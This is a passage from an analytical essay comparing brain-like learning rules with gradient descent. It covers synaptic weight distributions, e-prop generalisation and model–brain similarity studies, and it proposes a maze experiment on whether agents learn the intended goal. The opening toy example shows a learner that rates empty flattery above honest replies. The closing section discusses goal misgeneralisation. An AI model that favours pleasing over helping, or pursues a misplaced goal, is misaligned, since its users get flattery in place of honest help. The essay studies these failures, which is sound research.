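| Rule | Weight on helping | Weight on pleasing | Rating of an honest but unwelcome reply | Rating of empty flattery |
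|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Both learners had the same data, objective and starting weights, and both used exact slopes. Yet the second learner gives about a third as much weight as the first to whether a reply helps. Its updates always stayed within about 22° of the gradient step, which is roughly the angle of the bear's update after settling. So a small angle to the gradient does not guarantee a similar result.

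Two changes to the example shrink the difference between the rules. If both weights start at 0.1, gradient descent gives helping a weight of 0.24 and the exponentiated rule gives it 0.20, so the starting point can matter as much as the rule. If the training data also include honest but unwelcome replies and empty flattery, correctly rated, both rules produce weights close to 1 and 0. The rule makes a difference when more than one set of weights fits the data, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

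### Synaptic strengths as a clue

The two rules should leave different patterns in the strengths of synapses. If a synapse's strength changes through many small, independent additions, the total change follows a bell curve. If it changes through many small multiplications, the change in the logarithm of its strength follows a bell curve. Strengths then tend towards a log-normal distribution, with many weak synapses and a few very strong ones.

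*Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) reports that measurements from several brain regions and species have generally found log-normal distributions of synaptic weights, although one recent study found two peaks, even on a logarithmic scale. The paper proposes using such data to test theories of how synapses change. "Geometry" means how a learning rule measures the size of a change. Gradient descent treats a rise from 1 to 2 as equal to a rise from 10 to 11, whereas the exponentiated rule treats it as equal to a rise from 10 to 20.

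The distribution alone is weak evidence, because ordinary training can produce something similar. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) compared networks that learned handwritten digits using backpropagation, a new brain-inspired rule and an earlier method, all with non-negative weights. The weights learned with backpropagation and the new rule closely fit a log-normal curve, while those learned with the earlier method had two peaks. A network can also keep its initial distribution if its weights change little during training.

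Measuring the same synapses before and after learning would be more informative. With an error slope of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, synapses with strengths of 1 and 10 would grow to 1.1 and 10.1 under gradient descent, but to about 1.11 and 11.05 under the exponentiated rule. If large synapses change in proportion to their size, the cortex could have excellent error signals and still tend toward different solutions from an AI trained by ordinary gradient descent.

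### How brain-like rules generalise

In *Beyond accuracy* (2022), Liu, Ghosh and colleagues asked whether brain-like rules find solutions that work as well on new data as those found by backpropagation. They used recurrent networks, in which neurons affect one another's later activity, so an error may stem from something many steps earlier. Engineers train these networks with backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as another layer and sends the error back through all of them. Al Mubasher and Awad think backpropagation is least brain-like here, because brains do not appear to store and replay a complete, ordered record of their past activity.

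Brain-like rules for recurrent networks leave out the parts of the gradient that a synapse could not know about. Suppose neuron A keeps half its activity from one step to the next. It also excites neuron B with a weight of 1, and B excites A with a weight of 0.75. If something raises A's activity by 1, then two steps later A is higher by

0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.75 = 1

A synapse onto A can track the first term by holding a fading trace of its own recent activity. It can't track the second term this way, because that term passes through B, which the synapse doesn't touch. A rule called e-prop multiplies the first term by a teaching signal from above and drops the second, so here it would capture only a quarter of the true effect. If B inhibited A with a weight of −0.75, the true effect would be −0.5 and the rule would get the sign wrong.

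Liu and colleagues compared backpropagation through time with three brain-like rules: e-prop, a version of e-prop with random feedback, and a rule that uses signals between nearby neurons to recover some of the gradient terms e-prop leaves out. They kept the data, objective and architecture the same for every rule. The networks learned to recognise digits presented as a sequence, to generate a pattern, and to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. Training accuracy was mostly comparable across the rules. On new examples, the brain-like rules lost more accuracy than backpropagation through time, and their results varied more from run to run.

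The team traced this to the curvature of the error around each solution. Near a minimum, moving a weight by a distance *d* raises the error by ½ × curvature × *d*². If new data shift the ideal weight by 0.1, the error rises by 0.01 for a solution with a curvature of 2 and by 0.25 for one with a curvature of 50, even if both fit the training data equally well. The brain-like rules tended to reach solutions with higher curvature.

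Gradient descent cannot settle in a valley that is too sharp for its steps. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by

1 − (learning rate) × (curvature)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 50, each step multiplies the weight's distance from the bottom of the valley by −4, so the weight jumps further away until it leaves the valley. If a rule moves the weight only a tenth as far along the gradient, the multiplier is 0.5 and the weight settles. Liu and colleagues proved for a simplified recurrent network that the highest curvature at which the weights can settle is inversely proportional to how far the rule moves them along the gradient. In their experiments, the brain-like rules moved the weights between 0.02 and 0.3 times as far along the gradient as backpropagation did.

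Backpropagation with its steps shortened to match the brain-like rules reached similarly sharp solutions and, like those rules, generalised worse than ordinary backpropagation. Raising the learning rate would not fix the brain-like rules, because it would enlarge the useless part of each update along with the useful part. Scaling up one such rule in this way made the numbers in the network overflow.

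This is good evidence that the choice of rule can affect generalisation, but the shortened steps limit what it implies about brains and AI, because two networks trained by backpropagation with different learning rates would show the same kind of difference. Curvature also predicts generalisation only loosely, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A brain might compensate for the shorter steps by learning fast at first and more slowly later, and Liu and colleagues suggest that serotonin neurons could control such a schedule. The finding concerns rules that drop parts of the gradient, so it may not apply to prospective configuration, which interferes less with existing knowledge in its proponents' simulations.

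### Comparing finished networks with brains

Three years later, in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) trained recurrent networks on versions of two tasks that monkeys had performed, and compared the networks' activity with recordings from the monkeys. The first task was a decision task that Valerio Mante's team published in 2013, and the second was a reaching task that David Sussillo's team published in 2015.

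No neuron in a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey, so the team measured similarity with the Procrustes distance. Activity over a task forms a shape in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the distance is the angle that remains after rotating one shape to fit the other as well as possible. Because networks become more like the recordings as they learn, the team compared learning rules at equal accuracy.

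Activity in networks trained with e-prop and with backpropagation through time was about equally similar to the monkeys' neural activity. On the reaching task, the two rules differed slightly near perfect accuracy, but changing the size of the initial weights made a larger difference than changing the rule. The network's architecture could also matter more than the rule. Lowering backpropagation's learning rate made its networks more like those trained with e-prop, which agrees with the 2022 result.

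Node perturbation, which disturbs the neurons at random, and evolution strategies, which test altered copies of the network, are older methods that did worse at the same accuracy. Switching between the two methods that receive detailed error signals therefore made little difference, while switching to a method that learns from single scores made more. This mildly supports critics who group brains with AI training and separate both from evolution. But the comparison covers two supervised tasks, and Liu and colleagues left out reinforcement learning.

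In a series of 2026 papers, Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher, compared more rules on one network and reached less stable conclusions. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used small image networks trained on 8,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The rules were backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. Another network was left untrained.

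He then showed the networks 720 photographs that three people had viewed during fMRI. For each of the 258,840 pairs of photographs, he calculated how differently a network responded to the two, and did the same for a brain area. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, so it is high if a network and a brain area find the same pairs similar. The images the networks trained on were 32 pixels wide, and Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, varied the width of the test photographs. The table combines scores from both papers:

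| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | First visual area, 32 pixels | First visual area, 224 pixels | Object area, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Spike timing | 57.4% | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| No training | 10.0% | 0.045 | 0.053 | −0.003 |

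In the object area, no two trained rules differed significantly, though their accuracies ranged from 38.8% to 75.0%. The recordings may be too noisy to reveal a difference, so this result may not mean that the rule hardly matters. When Leutenegger compared each person's object-area recordings with the average of the other two people's, the score was only 0.018. In the first visual area, a single number for each photograph's brightness scored 0.054, as well as the best network did.

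The ranking of learning rules by similarity to the first visual area changed repeatedly. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) first reported that local rules preserved this similarity better than backpropagation did. Leutenegger withdrew the claim after finding that the code had normalised the predictive coding and spike-timing networks differently from the others. After the fix, training with predictive coding reduced the similarity by 0.040 and backpropagation by 0.031. This result is still little evidence about predictive coding as a theory, because his version changed the first layer's weights by only about 2% and never updated the third layer.

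The untrained network's lead in the same area also depended on how the data were analysed. That lead had suggested that architecture explains early vision better than learning does. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, repeated the comparison with 28 versions of the analysis. The untrained network was clearly ahead of the trained one in 5, clearly behind in 9 and indistinguishable from it in 14. In a second dataset, which covered eight people and was normalised in the usual way, it was never clearly ahead. When he fitted a formula to predict the brain's responses from each network's activity, the network trained with backpropagation came out ahead in both datasets.

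The similarity between e-prop and backpropagation in recurrent networks is well supported on two tasks. The image studies can't yet show how the learning rules rank or that architecture matters most. The feedback alignment and spike-timing networks also started with weights about 2.4 times larger than those of the other networks, and the monkey comparison found that initial weights can matter more than the rule.

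### From representations to goals

Two learners can have identical representations and still pursue different things. In the reply-rating example, both learners had the same internal signals for helping and pleasing, so the distance between their representations was zero. They differed only in how much weight they gave each signal, and those weights determined which reply each preferred when the signals favored different replies.

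Generalisation scores don't measure a network's goals either. A network that loses five points of accuracy on new digits makes more mistakes, but that isn't evidence of a preference. An agent with a misplaced goal might be as competent as before but pursue something else. None of the experiments above measured what a network pursues, and most of them trained networks on correct answers instead of rewards. People don't pursue their own reward signal, but they are only one kind of learner, so this can't show whether the learning rule is responsible.

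The learning rule could affect a system's goals. *Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain machine interfaces*, a 2025 conference poster, proposes that equally successful learning rules differ in how they change neural activity that has no effect on the output. Activity that doesn't affect the output during training could affect it later, when circumstances change.

The brain may also learn selectively from its experiences. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, describes a circuit in which reward or attention signals activate one class of inhibitory neurons. These silence a second class that normally suppresses activity in the dendrites, which allows synapses there to change. A learner with such a gate would learn most from the moments its reward circuitry marked as important, while standard training adjusts the weights after every batch.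 Given the same experiences, the two could in effect train on different data.

A direct experiment would put a simulated agent in a maze and reward it for reaching a red box that always stands in a brightly lit corner. During training, an agent that has learned to seek the box behaves identically to one that has learned to seek the corner. After training, the experimenter would move the box and record where the agent goes. The experimenter would also block the usual route, because an agent that had only memorised a path would get stuck, while one seeking a destination would look for another way there.

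The agents would have the same architecture and starting weights and would differ only in how they assign credit:

| Learning rule | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Benchmark |
| Backpropagation with shorter steps | Separates the effect of the rule from the effect of step length |
| Feedback alignment | Gives each neuron its own error, but a crude one |
| Prospective configuration | Changes activity before synapses |
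| Node perturbation | Gives every neuron the same score |

In reinforcement learning, an agent's choices determine what it experiences next, so agents with different learning rules would soon be learning from different data. To prevent this, every agent could learn from the same recorded attempts by predicting the reward for each action. Each agent would train until it earned, say, 95% of the available reward, so that the comparison was between equally skilled agents.

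Each trained agent counts as one observation, however many times it runs the maze. If 30% of agents trained with one rule and 50% of agents trained with another went to the corner, detecting the difference reliably would take about 90 agents per rule, or 450 for all five rules. That is feasible with small networks, but the five training runs per rule in Leutenegger's studies would be far too few.

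The experimenter should also vary how often the box and the corner are in different places during training, for instance in 0%, 2% or 10% of attempts. Pope expects data to matter more than the details of learning, so he should predict that these percentages affect where the agents go much more than the rule does. If the rule still affected where they went at 10%, his lifetime comparison would depend on finding out which rule the cortex uses. If the rule mattered only at 0%, developers could reduce its effect by adding attempts in which the box and the corner are in different places, as with the flattering replies.
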